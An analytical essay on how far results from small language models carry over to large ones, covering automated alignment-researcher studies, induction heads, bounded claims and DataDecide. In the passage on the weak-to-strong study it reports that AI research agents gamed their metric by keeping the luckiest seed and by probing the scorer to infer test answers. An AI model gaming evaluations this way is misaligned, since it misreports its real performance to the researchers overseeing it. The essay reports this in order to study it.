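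On the strict view, it is also hard to explain why doubt should stop at the target scale. Two 90-billion-parameter runs can differ by chance, and the developer's next model will have a different recipe. If a trend over four model sizes were no evidence because it might fail at the next size, a result from this year's large model would be no evidence about next year's. The weight given to a trend must depend on the outcome being predicted, how far the trend is extrapolated, and how accurate similar extrapolations have been.

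### Behaviours that small models do not have

Researchers can fit a trend only if there is something to measure at the small sizes. They call an ability emergent when it seems to be absent in small models and present in large ones. König and colleagues point out that, by definition, nobody can study an emergent behaviour in proxies below the size at which it appears.

The practical difficulty is knowing when this applies, because in small runs a missed effect looks the same as a useless change.

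One reply is to measure something else in the small model. Koh and colleagues, for example, look for the measure that best tracks the large model's score. Such a measure can save a developer many later large runs if it keeps working, but someone has to train large models first to find it. Anyone who answers the argument from emergence this way must therefore accept the argument that small-model experiments alone cannot show that their results hold for large models.

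Weak small models can also change what researchers look for. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods using models with at most 4 billion parameters. Ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the models were not capable enough. The researchers think these ideas might work on stronger models. Agents that follow scores from small models will abandon such ideas early, so nobody will have a promising method of that kind to try on a large model.

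### A method found on two small models

The same study has the best-known example of a method that did well on small models and then disappointed on a large one. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know whether AI agents could do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They chose to study weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

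Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. The best score is what the same model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best score is 80%, a student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

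The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Both are open models from Alibaba. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000, and their best method reached 0.97.

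That number comes from a search run. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and saw a score each time, so the test data effectively became part of the search. Some agents retrained with many seeds and kept the luckiest result, and some worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

A fairer test is whether the methods work on new tasks, for which the researchers allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method had PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. That method relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

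The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Neither reports a trial of the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4.

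They tried correcting the weak teacher's labels. Before any training, they prompted the strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings of the question, and recorded how strongly it preferred one. They used these preferences to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, trained the strong model on the corrected labels, and repeated the process. On Anthropic's production data, the preferences were too weak to correct much.

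Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit Sonnet 4's judgement well enough. They had it choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. Anthropic also stresses that the trial covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Even so, both conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The result is better evidence for that conclusion than for a claim about model size. The researchers changed the model, the data and the training system between the small-model search and the Sonnet 4 trial, and any of these changes could explain the missing gain. The coding result shows that a method can fail on a new task even when the model stays the same.

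### Ten methods that kept working on larger models

A study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had a more encouraging outcome. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel on a single open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

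The researchers then applied one leading method for each behaviour to a larger model:

| Model used in the search | Larger model | Size ratio | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 3.8 billion | Olmo, 7 billion | 1.8 | Jailbreaks |
| Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | 2 | Prompt injection, sycophancy, reward hacking |
| Olmo, 7 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 2 | Concealing uncertainty, social bias |
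| Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 2.7 | Hallucination |
| Phi, 3.8 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 3.7 | Privacy violation |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 9 billion | 4.5 | Deception |
| Llama, 3 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 4.7 | Power seeking |

In all ten cases, the larger model did better with the method than without it on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This was not a completely fresh test, because the researchers had used the small model's score on that benchmark to decide which method to carry over. The larger models generally did better with the methods on Petri too, and the researchers had not used Petri scores to choose the methods. Petri is a tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge rates the worst behaviour.

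Four of the ten jumps also switched model families, such as from Llama to Phi. If the methods had relied on quirks of a single model, they should have failed in these four cases.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. In April the researchers tried one method on a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published, using new data and a new training system. In August they tried ten methods on open models of at most 14 billion parameters, and six of the ten jumps in size at most doubled the model. A method could work after every jump in the table and still fail at a hundred times the size.

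The August agents also had a more varied target, because they had to improve three to five benchmark scores at once and scored zero overall if any failed to improve. When Chen and colleagues removed this requirement for jailbreaks and had each of three teams optimise a single benchmark, every team did well on its own benchmark. On benchmarks the teams had not optimised, the winning methods' average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is strong evidence that a search can exploit quirks of a benchmark. In both studies, though, the agents trained only one student model at a time, so it is still unknown whether a search across several small models would produce methods that work on much larger ones.

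The August study also cannot refute the argument from emergence. Chen and colleagues excluded any pairing of behaviour and model in which the small model already scored above 0.9 on one of the benchmarks, because it had too little room to improve. The study would therefore have missed a failure that barely exists at 2 billion parameters but becomes serious in a much larger model. The researchers themselves warn that some failures may be too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark, and then become dangerous in their successors.

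### A search on the large model itself

Chen and colleagues also report an experiment on an early checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

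The agents developed their solutions on the Opus checkpoint itself and used none of the ten methods from the small models, so this is not evidence that small-model methods carry over. The agents could only write training data, not invent new training methods, and they optimised for the Petri audit instead of the public benchmarks.

If anything, the experiment does what the strict view recommends. It also shows that matching the scale does not remove every gap. The checkpoint was a stand-in for a finished model, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The 65% also comes from the kind of audit that the agents were optimising, with no held-out test.

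### What small runs are still for

Someone who holds the strict view can still use small runs to find bugs, learn how an effect works in small models, and produce candidates for a large-scale test. On this view, the agents in the August study found ten candidates and showed that they work in models of up to 14 billion parameters, or fewer for some behaviours. Anyone who wants to use one on a 90-billion-parameter model would have to test it at that size.

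A supporter of this view who uses small runs to pick candidates is still treating those runs as evidence about the target, even if that evidence is too weak to settle the question. If small-model results carried no information about large models, a team might as well choose at random between the method that scored 0.97 and one that scored 0.23.

The most common objection is that testing at the target scale takes too much compute. By the estimate cited earlier, final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the total was enough for about ten sets of those runs. Testing ten changes one at a time, plus a baseline, would have required eleven.

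Fine-tuning takes less compute. The winning solution for the Opus checkpoint used only about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic estimates that this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The difference in scale still matters when a search needs hundreds of attempts. Chen and colleagues also ran a search directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, giving each of twelve agents eight chips for a week. This used about 47 chip-hours per scored attempt, compared with about half an hour of training in the small-model experiments.

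A developer can sometimes avoid the second large run. König and colleagues describe designs that fit many small experiments into a single training run. To find out how much a model memorises, for instance, researchers can randomly include some documents in the training data, leave out similar ones, and compare the finished model's loss on the two groups. This gives evidence at full size for little extra compute. However, all the documents change the same parameters, so one document can affect the results for another. The design also needs a separate outcome for each document. It cannot show whether mathematical text improves reasoning, because reasoning ability belongs to the model as a whole, and a single model has either trained on the text or not.

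## The view that each model size supports its own limited claim

On the third view, a team that has results from 1-billion-parameter models but cannot run the full-size experiment should report those results as findings about models of roughly that size, and name the evidence that would extend them. Supporters of this view group runs into tiers, each supporting a stated kind of claim, and set a separate claim boundary for each tier. The claim boundary is the explicit limit on which models, sizes and conditions a finding covers.

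A model's size affects what researchers can claim about it, partly because it affects which experiments they can do. They can remove each component of a tiny model in turn and trace how the model arrives at a prediction, but with a very large model they may only be able to observe what changes during training. A group at Anthropic graded its own evidence separately for each class of model, which makes the consequences unusually easy to see.

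### How an induction head copies

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how language models use the earlier part of a text. Models usually predict the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th because they have more preceding text to use. The researchers call this improvement in-context learning and measure it as the difference in loss between the two positions.

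Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer of a transformer has several. An induction head is an attention head that follows a copying rule. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token:

A B … A → B

Suppose a story mentions "Ms Okafor", and a page later the model has to predict the word after another "Ms", assuming for simplicity that each word is one token. A head in an earlier layer has stored, at the position of "Okafor", the information that the previous token was "Ms". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "Ms" against this information, finds the position of "Okafor", and raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because the induction head depends on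 the earlier head's output.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even two that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

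### Two claims in three classes of model

The researchers considered a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and a stronger one, that they contribute most of it. They graded the evidence for both claims in three classes of model: small models with only attention heads, small models that also had MLP layers, and large models with MLP layers. MLP layers process the information at each position separately and are part of nearly every language model in use.

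| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation, which means removing a head from a trained model and measuring how its predictions change. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

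Olsson and colleagues had no full set of ablations for the large models, so they relied mostly on timing. Induction heads form abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, in-context learning rises from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stays there. The timing suggests a link, but some other change at the same moment could be causing both. The timing is also less precise for the large models, where the researchers had only about 15 saved copies from the whole of training.

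"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports direct observations from a 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads met the copying definition of an induction head but also did something more abstract. When given a sentence in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word in the earlier languages that should come next in the translation. This makes it plausible that induction heads do a lot in large models, but a few examples cannot show how much.

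### Why the stronger claim weakens sooner

Researchers only need cases where induction heads help to show that the heads contribute something, but to show that the heads contribute the majority, they have to measure the total and rule out that everything else adds up to more.

Ablation can measure the induction heads' share of in-context learning in an attention-only model, where in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads. With MLP layers, the contributions no longer simply add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in-context learning totals 0.4. Induction heads contribute 0.1 on their own, MLP layers contribute 0.1 on their own, and the remaining 0.2 requires both. Removing the induction heads then lowers the total by 0.3, which suggests that they account for three-quarters of it. But removing the MLP layers also lowers it by 0.3, and they cannot both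 account for three-quarters. The ablation still shows that induction heads matter, but it no longer measures their share.

This is why the grade for the stronger claim drops as soon as the models have MLP layers, while the grade for the weaker claim stays the same. Large models add another problem because they have more heads, so they may have room for mechanisms that don't fit in small models, and some of these could form in the same window as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis.

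The columns differ in more than model size. The models the researchers call full-scale range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the 6-layer model in this group has the same width and number of heads per layer as the 6-layer small model with MLPs. The evidence about the full-scale model is weaker mainly because the researchers did not ablate it. Tiers that appear to be based on model size can therefore partly reflect which experiments researchers had time to run.

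One of the paper's six arguments is an inference from small models to large ones. The large models go through the same abrupt change as the small ones, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after, so the simplest explanation is that both use the same mechanism. The researchers grade this argument only as "analogy" and advise caution about extrapolating to models many orders of magnitude larger.

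### How much the copying rule explains

Even for the smallest models, the strong grade applies only to the claim that induction heads matter. A full description of how they work needs further evidence.

Other researchers later used a method called causal scrubbing to test the simple description in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. A hypothesis about a model implies that some of the information flowing through it is irrelevant to the result. The researchers replace that information with the corresponding information from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should be about as good as before.

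They measured loss only at places where copying is likely to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received all their input from an unrelated text. The score of a hypothesis is the percentage of this 0.053 difference that it recovers.

The first hypothesis was close to the story about "Ms Okafor". In it, the head compares the current token with the information left by the previous-token head, then copies the token it finds. The hypothesis recovered 35% of the difference, giving a loss of about 0.194. Tested separately, the part about what the head copies recovered 90%, the part about what it searches through 79%, and the part about what it searches for only 51%.

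A broader hypothesis recovered 89%, for a loss of about 0.166. It allowed the heads to use the last three tokens when matching, included other first-layer heads, and accounted for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as just after a quotation mark. Another version had scored 91%, but the researchers chose the 89% version because it was more specific about what the first-layer heads were doing.

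The 35% does not contradict the ablations. Some of the people who discovered induction heads guessed the result roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them. They knew that the copying rule was a simplification, which a reader who saw only "strong, causal" might not realize.

### The parts of a bounded claim

The work on induction heads suggests that a claim should state the models tested, the range of sizes, the conditions, the kind of evidence, and what would extend the claim.

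A description such as "small transformers" is too vague to identify the models a claim covers. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, forms some of its induction heads in a different way, using information about each token's position that their own models do not store in the same place. Two models of the same size can therefore produce the same copying behaviour by different means. The description should also give the number of training runs. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 models once, so they could not measure how much the results depend on the seed.

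A claim has to specify the range of model sizes that its evidence covers. Olsson and colleagues observed the abrupt change in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they ran ablations only in models of up to six layers. A summary such as "ablations and training curves in models of up to 13 billion parameters" would be misleading, because readers would think the ablations, which are the stronger evidence, also covered the largest models.

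Conditions include the training data, the stage of training and the outcome measured, which turned out to matter most in this case. Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues noted this usage but measured loss instead. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured both few-shot learning and loss.

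Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads do both jobs, which had made induction heads look more important in earlier ablations. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division between the two measures in three differently built models. Reading "the majority of in-context learning" as few-shot learning therefore goes beyond what the original evidence covered, and later evidence contradicts that reading.

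The kind of evidence matters because a mechanism can be easy to detect without being important to the model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on natural text, some with short copying exercises mixed in, where a string of random tokens appeared twice. The exercises reliably made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. When the researchers removed the 2% of heads in each layer that scored highest for induction, the largest relative damage was to models trained on natural text alone, which showed less induction activity but depended more on the heads that produced it.

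Their study also shows that the limits of a claim can be easy to miss. Sabry and Belz chose the length and frequency of the exercises using the 130-million-parameter model, then kept the same settings for the two larger sizes. Their finding at 1 billion parameters therefore applies to exercises tuned for a model an eighth of that size. Longer or rarer exercises might have helped the larger model.

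The last part of a claim is the test to run next. For the hypothesis about induction heads, this was an ablation study in larger models with MLP layers. Yin and Steinhardt have since run one on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their study does not settle the broader question of whether circuits in general recur at larger sizes.

With all five parts included, the best-supported version of the original claim might read: "In attention-only transformers with two to six layers, each trained once on about 10 billion tokens, ablations indicate that induction heads produce most of the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Extending this to larger models would require ablations in models with MLP layers." Olsson and colleagues wanted to test a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large transformers.

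### One finding at four sizes

An example shows how the permitted claim changes with model size. Suppose a team suspects that models recall a fact better when the training text states it in five different wordings than when it repeats one sentence five times. The team makes up people with birthplaces and jobs, trains models on text written each way, and measures recall as the percentage of questions about these people that a model answers correctly.

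| Tier | Permitted sentence | Overclaim | Test needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | "In a two-layer model trained only on made-up facts, varied wording raised recall by 40 points, averaged over ten seeds." | "Language models learn facts better from varied wording." | Mix the facts into ordinary web text and train models of several sizes. |
| Under 1 billion parameters | "In models of 150, 400 and 900 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text, varied wording raised recall by 12, 10 and 9 points, averaged over five seeds." | "Varied wording adds about 10 points of recall at any size." | Try it on much larger models from more than one developer. |
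| Open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters | "Extra training with varied wording raised recall by 5, 4 and 3 points more than extra training with repeated wording, in three open models of 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters." | "Developers should vary the wording of facts when they pretrain large models." | Vary the wording during the pretraining of a frontier model. |
| Frontier model | "In one pretraining run of this model, recall was 2 points higher for facts in varied wording than for facts in repeated wording." | "Frontier models learn better from varied wording." | Repeat the test in the next model and in another developer's model. |

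This table is an illustration and not a standard. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a 3-billion-parameter model would fall between two tiers.

The toy experiment shows the largest effect but supports the narrowest claim. Its model trains only on made-up facts, so the experiment leaves out the competition for parameters between facts and other text that happens in real training.

In the third row, the team changed the kind of training as well as the model size. It could not afford to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model, so it gave finished models extra training instead. The gain fell from 9 points at 900 million parameters to 5 points at 8 billion, and the cause could be the larger size, the different training, or both. The team can say that the gain shrank with size within each of the two middle tiers, but it should not draw a single curve through all six points.

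The frontier result comes from a design like the one König and colleagues describe for memorisation. The developer randomly assigns facts to the two wordings within a single run. With thousands of facts, the estimate of 2 points can be precise for that run. But it comes from one run with one recipe, and recall of made-up facts is a narrow outcome. The developer would not know whether rewriting a whole corpus in varied wording would produce a more capable model.

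Some claims about this finding hold at more sizes than others. Varied wording helped in all eight models, but by at least 10 points in only three. It is safer to say that varied wording will probably help at an untested size than to predict a particular gain, although a gain that shrinks from 12 points to 2 might also disappear.

### Tiers in current practice

Researchers sometimes base the explicit tiers they publish on something other than model size. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) base theirs on how the data had been used before. They had models write 16 solutions to each geometry problem and studied how often the solutions included a correct answer and how often an automatic method then picked it out.

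In their supplement, they sort the evidence into four tiers and state what each can be used for. The main tier, which supports the headline measurements, comes from 441 hard problems, a set they fixed before generating the primary set of solutions. Older problem sets, which they had examined repeatedly while building the system, support matched comparisons between methods. A development tier supports only exploratory tests of possible improvements, and they warn that its rankings can vary across models and seeds. Results on related tasks provide context.

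A second table lists each claim with its evidence and scope. On the 441 problems, for example, the 16 solutions included a correct answer 68.9% of the time, but the selection method chose one only 38.0% of the time. The researchers mark this gap as supported for comparisons on identical sets of solutions. Their caution about the development tier was justified, because one way of training the selector raised accuracy by 4.93 points on the development problems but lowered it by 9.24 points on an older set of hard problems.

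Stating the limits of a claim is of little use if the evidence behind it is lost. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) checked how often outsiders could reconstruct a published evaluation result from what its creators had released. They used a fixed version of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI evaluations built for software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. Of the 124 evaluations that met their criteria, 110 (89%) lacked the evidence needed to replay the historical claim. Only the other 14 could go on to the next step of the analysis.

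Qin and Tong reviewed 103 of the 110 without regard to the results. In 47 of these, nothing securely linked the available evidence to the published claim. Another 35 lacked the observations needed for a comparison, and 9 lacked records of a judge's decisions. The evaluations may still work well, and anyone can rerun many of them today, but a new run produces new evidence and cannot show what the original evidence supported. Qin and Tong apply their 89% figure only to this version of this collection, not to AI evaluations in general.

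Where the evidence had survived, they asked which conclusions depended on how one scores it. If D is the recorded evidence, F is the set of acceptable scoring rules and q is the question, the possible answers are

I = {q(V(f; D)) : f ∈ F}

where V(f; D) is the result of applying scoring rule f to the evidence. The evidence settles the question if this set has only one member.

Under the published scoring rule of AgentDojo, a security test for AI agents, attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.0 20.8% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 27.2% of the time. Another documented rule, which Qin and Tong consider open to dispute, reverses the order, with 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The five rules they examined produce two different full rankings, but Claude 3.5 did best under all of them. As with induction heads, the more modest claim, here about which model is safest,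 holds under a change that undermines the more ambitious claim about the full ranking.

### Several questions on one ladder

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book on how the software that runs a model affects its measured performance, argues that no single ranking, such as the four tiers in the invented example, can show which evidence is better. It recommends recording several independent properties of each result, including provenance (who measured it), validation (whether anyone repeated it), scope (which models, tasks and hardware it covers) and status (whether a later result has replaced it).

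Verma's own results show why whether a result is reliable for one model and whether it applies to others are separate questions. In one early measurement, a technique for reusing earlier computation changed the generated text on 40% of prompts. Repeated runs gave 51.5%, so the first figure was unreliable even for the model tested. In another experiment, switching between two ways of scoring a common knowledge test made a large difference for a Qwen model, a smaller one for a Llama model and almost none for a Mistral model, which repeated runs on Qwen alone could not have revealed.

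A result can hold across several model families but be tested only in a very narrow range of sizes. Verma confirmed one effect in three families, which is reassuring about differences between developers, but all three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Suppose the team with the 90-billion-parameter model has two results to go on. Three laboratories have each found, with ten seeds, that a change helps 900-million-parameter models. One laboratory has trained a single pair of 70-billion-parameter models and found that the change hurts. The ladder ranks the second result higher because its models are larger, but a result from one pair could easily be due to chance. The first result is reliable, but its models are a hundred times smaller than the target. Which result should count for more depends on how much results vary between seeds and how often effects of this kind reverse with size, and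 the ladder's tiers include neither.

Tiers can still be a useful shorthand if the other properties appear alongside them, but they cause problems when "tier 3" replaces the description. Classifying Yue and Qu's supplement by model size would be almost meaningless, because their main generator has 7 billion parameters and the distinctions they care about concern how often they had already looked at the data.

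### When the limited claim leaves the question open

Carefully limited claims can also be unhelpful. A developer about to pretrain a 90-billion-parameter model has to decide whether to vary the wording of its training text, and a precise statement about 900-million-parameter models is not enough to decide that. If every claim must stop at the largest model tested, the only advice left for the developer is to run the experiment at full size, which already followed from the strict view.

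Defenders of small-model research like to reply with an example from medicine. In the 1990s the cancer researcher Judah Folkman was working on drugs that stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. Two of them, angiostatin and endostatin, had striking effects in mice, and in 1998 the New York Times put the work on its front page. According to The Harvard Crimson, Folkman had wanted the coverage to begin with a plain statement that his team could "take good care of" a mouse with cancer. In later versions of the remark, he offers to cure the mouse, but he told the Crimson that he never used the word "cure".

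Defenders of this view consider a claim limited to the model size tested exemplary science, because it reports a real achievement without going beyond the evidence. Researchers can control and dissect a mouse, or a two-layer transformer, in ways that are impossible with a patient or a frontier model. Once they understand the simple case, they know what to look for in the complicated one and can check which parts of the explanation still hold. Defenders therefore object when a journal rejects a careful result about small networks because it might not apply to large ones, since testing whether it applies is the next step.

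The history of endostatin gives this reply some support, but it also shows how much the mouse results left open. At first, other laboratories could not confirm Folkman's results even in mice. *The promise of anti-angiogenic cancer therapy* describes how members of the US National Cancer Institute visited his laboratory to find out why. The likely causes were differences in how the laboratories stored, purified and injected the drug, and the institute later got it to work. So Folkman's sentence about mice needed its own conditions, whether or not it would hold for people.

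Results in people were mixed. According to the Harvard Gazette (2005), the press promoted endostatin as a cure in 1998 and Fortune magazine called it a failure seven years later, and both claims were great exaggerations. By then, doctors in China had used it to treat 486 patients with lung cancer. Folkman's general idea did lead to medicines. In 2004, US regulators approved bevacizumab, the first drug designed to block tumour blood vessels. But *Anti-angiogenic therapies in cancer* notes that many candidates with encouraging preclinical results failed in clinical trials, and that the approved drugs had limited effects and met with resistance.

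Nobody could have worked out from the mice alone which drugs would succeed. The limited claim was correct and worth following up, but it did not include the odds of success. Researchers who want to give odds for a larger model can add a separate prediction to their finding. The team in the invented example might write that varied wording helped in every model up to 70 billion parameters, and that it expects a gain of 0 to 3 points at 90 billion. Readers can then rely on the finding even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Olsson and colleagues did much the same. They published a bold hypothesis about large models and graded the evidence for it as medium, partly to encourage others to report indirect evidence before it was conclusive. Yin and Steinhardt could then test the hypothesis.

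A prediction like this can also guide how much to spend on the next experiment. After the National Cancer Institute reproduced the mouse results, it planned first-phase trials of human endostatin at two sites, with about 15 to 25 patients. The developer could similarly vary the wording of a few thousand facts in its next large run, at almost no extra cost, before deciding whether to rewrite the rest of its training text.

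## Do rankings of data and training methods hold at larger scale?

Small models may put datasets and training methods in the right order even when they get the size of the differences wrong.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for good ways of selecting fine-tuning data. The researchers ran the search with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tried seven of the selections on a 7-billion-parameter model.

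| Selection | Score at 1.5 billion | Score at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 44.54 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 39.47 |

Seven selections make 21 pairs, and the same selection scores better in both models for 17 of them, so the decision accuracy is 81%. Some errors are more serious than others. A developer who trusted the small model and picked selection 2 over selection 1 would lose 0.02 points. Selections 6 and 7 were almost tied at 1.5 billion parameters, but a developer who chose 7 would lose 5 points at 7 billion.

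### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

Few developers can calculate decision accuracy for pretraining data, because they would have to train a large model on every dataset, including the ones they would normally reject. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did so for 25 datasets in *DataDecide*. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 chip-hours to train. The datasets were well-known web collections, variants without code or Reddit posts, mixtures of two collections, and versions with stricter quality filters.

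DataDecide ranked pretraining datasets by their models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The rankings at 150 million and 1 billion parameters agreed on about 80% of dataset pairs. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Agreement rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the compute used for the smaller runs.

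How easy the rankings were to predict varied widely between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, models with 100,000 times less compute than the target gave useful rankings. MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, was also easy to predict. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, took much more compute to predict. SocialIQA, on everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the rankings better than guessing were partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models.

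Some of the errors probably come from noise in the large models' scores. On most tests, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Averaging over three seeds reduces this noise, but not enough to reliably rank two datasets that perform almost equally well.

### Why fitted curves did not beat a simple ranking

A ranking at one size ignores trends. If dataset A is slightly ahead at 150 million parameters but B is improving faster, a fitted curve could reveal that B will win. Magnusson and colleagues tested this with eight scaling-law methods. Their standard version first predicts loss L from compute C, then accuracy from loss:

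L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Each of the eight methods involved fitting the constants separately for each dataset and choosing the dataset with the highest predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters. None of them led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute.

One reason is that extrapolation helps only when two datasets change places between the small models and the target. Most pairs must have kept their order, since the simple ranking reached 80%. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Curve fitting also takes more compute, since it needs models of at least three sizes. Each dataset gets its own seven constants, so a small error in one curve can put the wrong dataset ahead.

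One could object that the small models behind these curves were not tuned well enough for a fair test. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by general rules for each model size, whereas Lourie and colleagues needed hundreds of configurations per size to get an accurate law. Magnusson and colleagues also call their eight methods baselines and leave room for better ones.

### Choosing benchmarks that small models can use

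A developer needs to know in advance which tests will give a reliable ranking. Heineman and colleagues propose comparing how far apart a benchmark places different models (the signal) with how much a single model's score fluctuates (the noise):

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / its average score

Suppose small models trained on different datasets score between 40 and 50 on one benchmark, and a single model's score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 points. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is roughly the range of scores divided by the standard deviation, is about 5. On a second benchmark, the scores range only from 60 to 63, but the standard deviation is 0.2, so the ratio is about 15. The second benchmark is the better guide, even though it separates the models less.

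On the DataDecide models, neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. Calculating the ratio takes almost no extra compute, because noise can be measured across the last checkpoints of each run, which the developer already has. This noise closely tracks the noise between runs with different starting parameters or data order.

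Developers can use the ratio to improve a benchmark as well as to choose one. Heineman and colleagues dropped noisy subtasks from benchmarks, and in some cases fewer than half of the questions predicted better than the full set. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also helped.

Their definition of signal depends only on the best and worst models. A single terrible dataset could therefore make a benchmark look informative even if the benchmark cannot distinguish between good datasets. The researchers tried about 20 other measures of spread, and many gave similar results, so this weakness may matter little for these 25 datasets. It could matter more to a developer choosing among only good datasets.

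Changing the metric can help even more. On two programming benchmarks, small models almost never produce a correct program, so their accuracy can't be used to compare datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. There, small-model results predicted which datasets would raise the probability the larger model gave to correct answers, but not which would help it solve more problems.

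### Scoring small models on worked solutions

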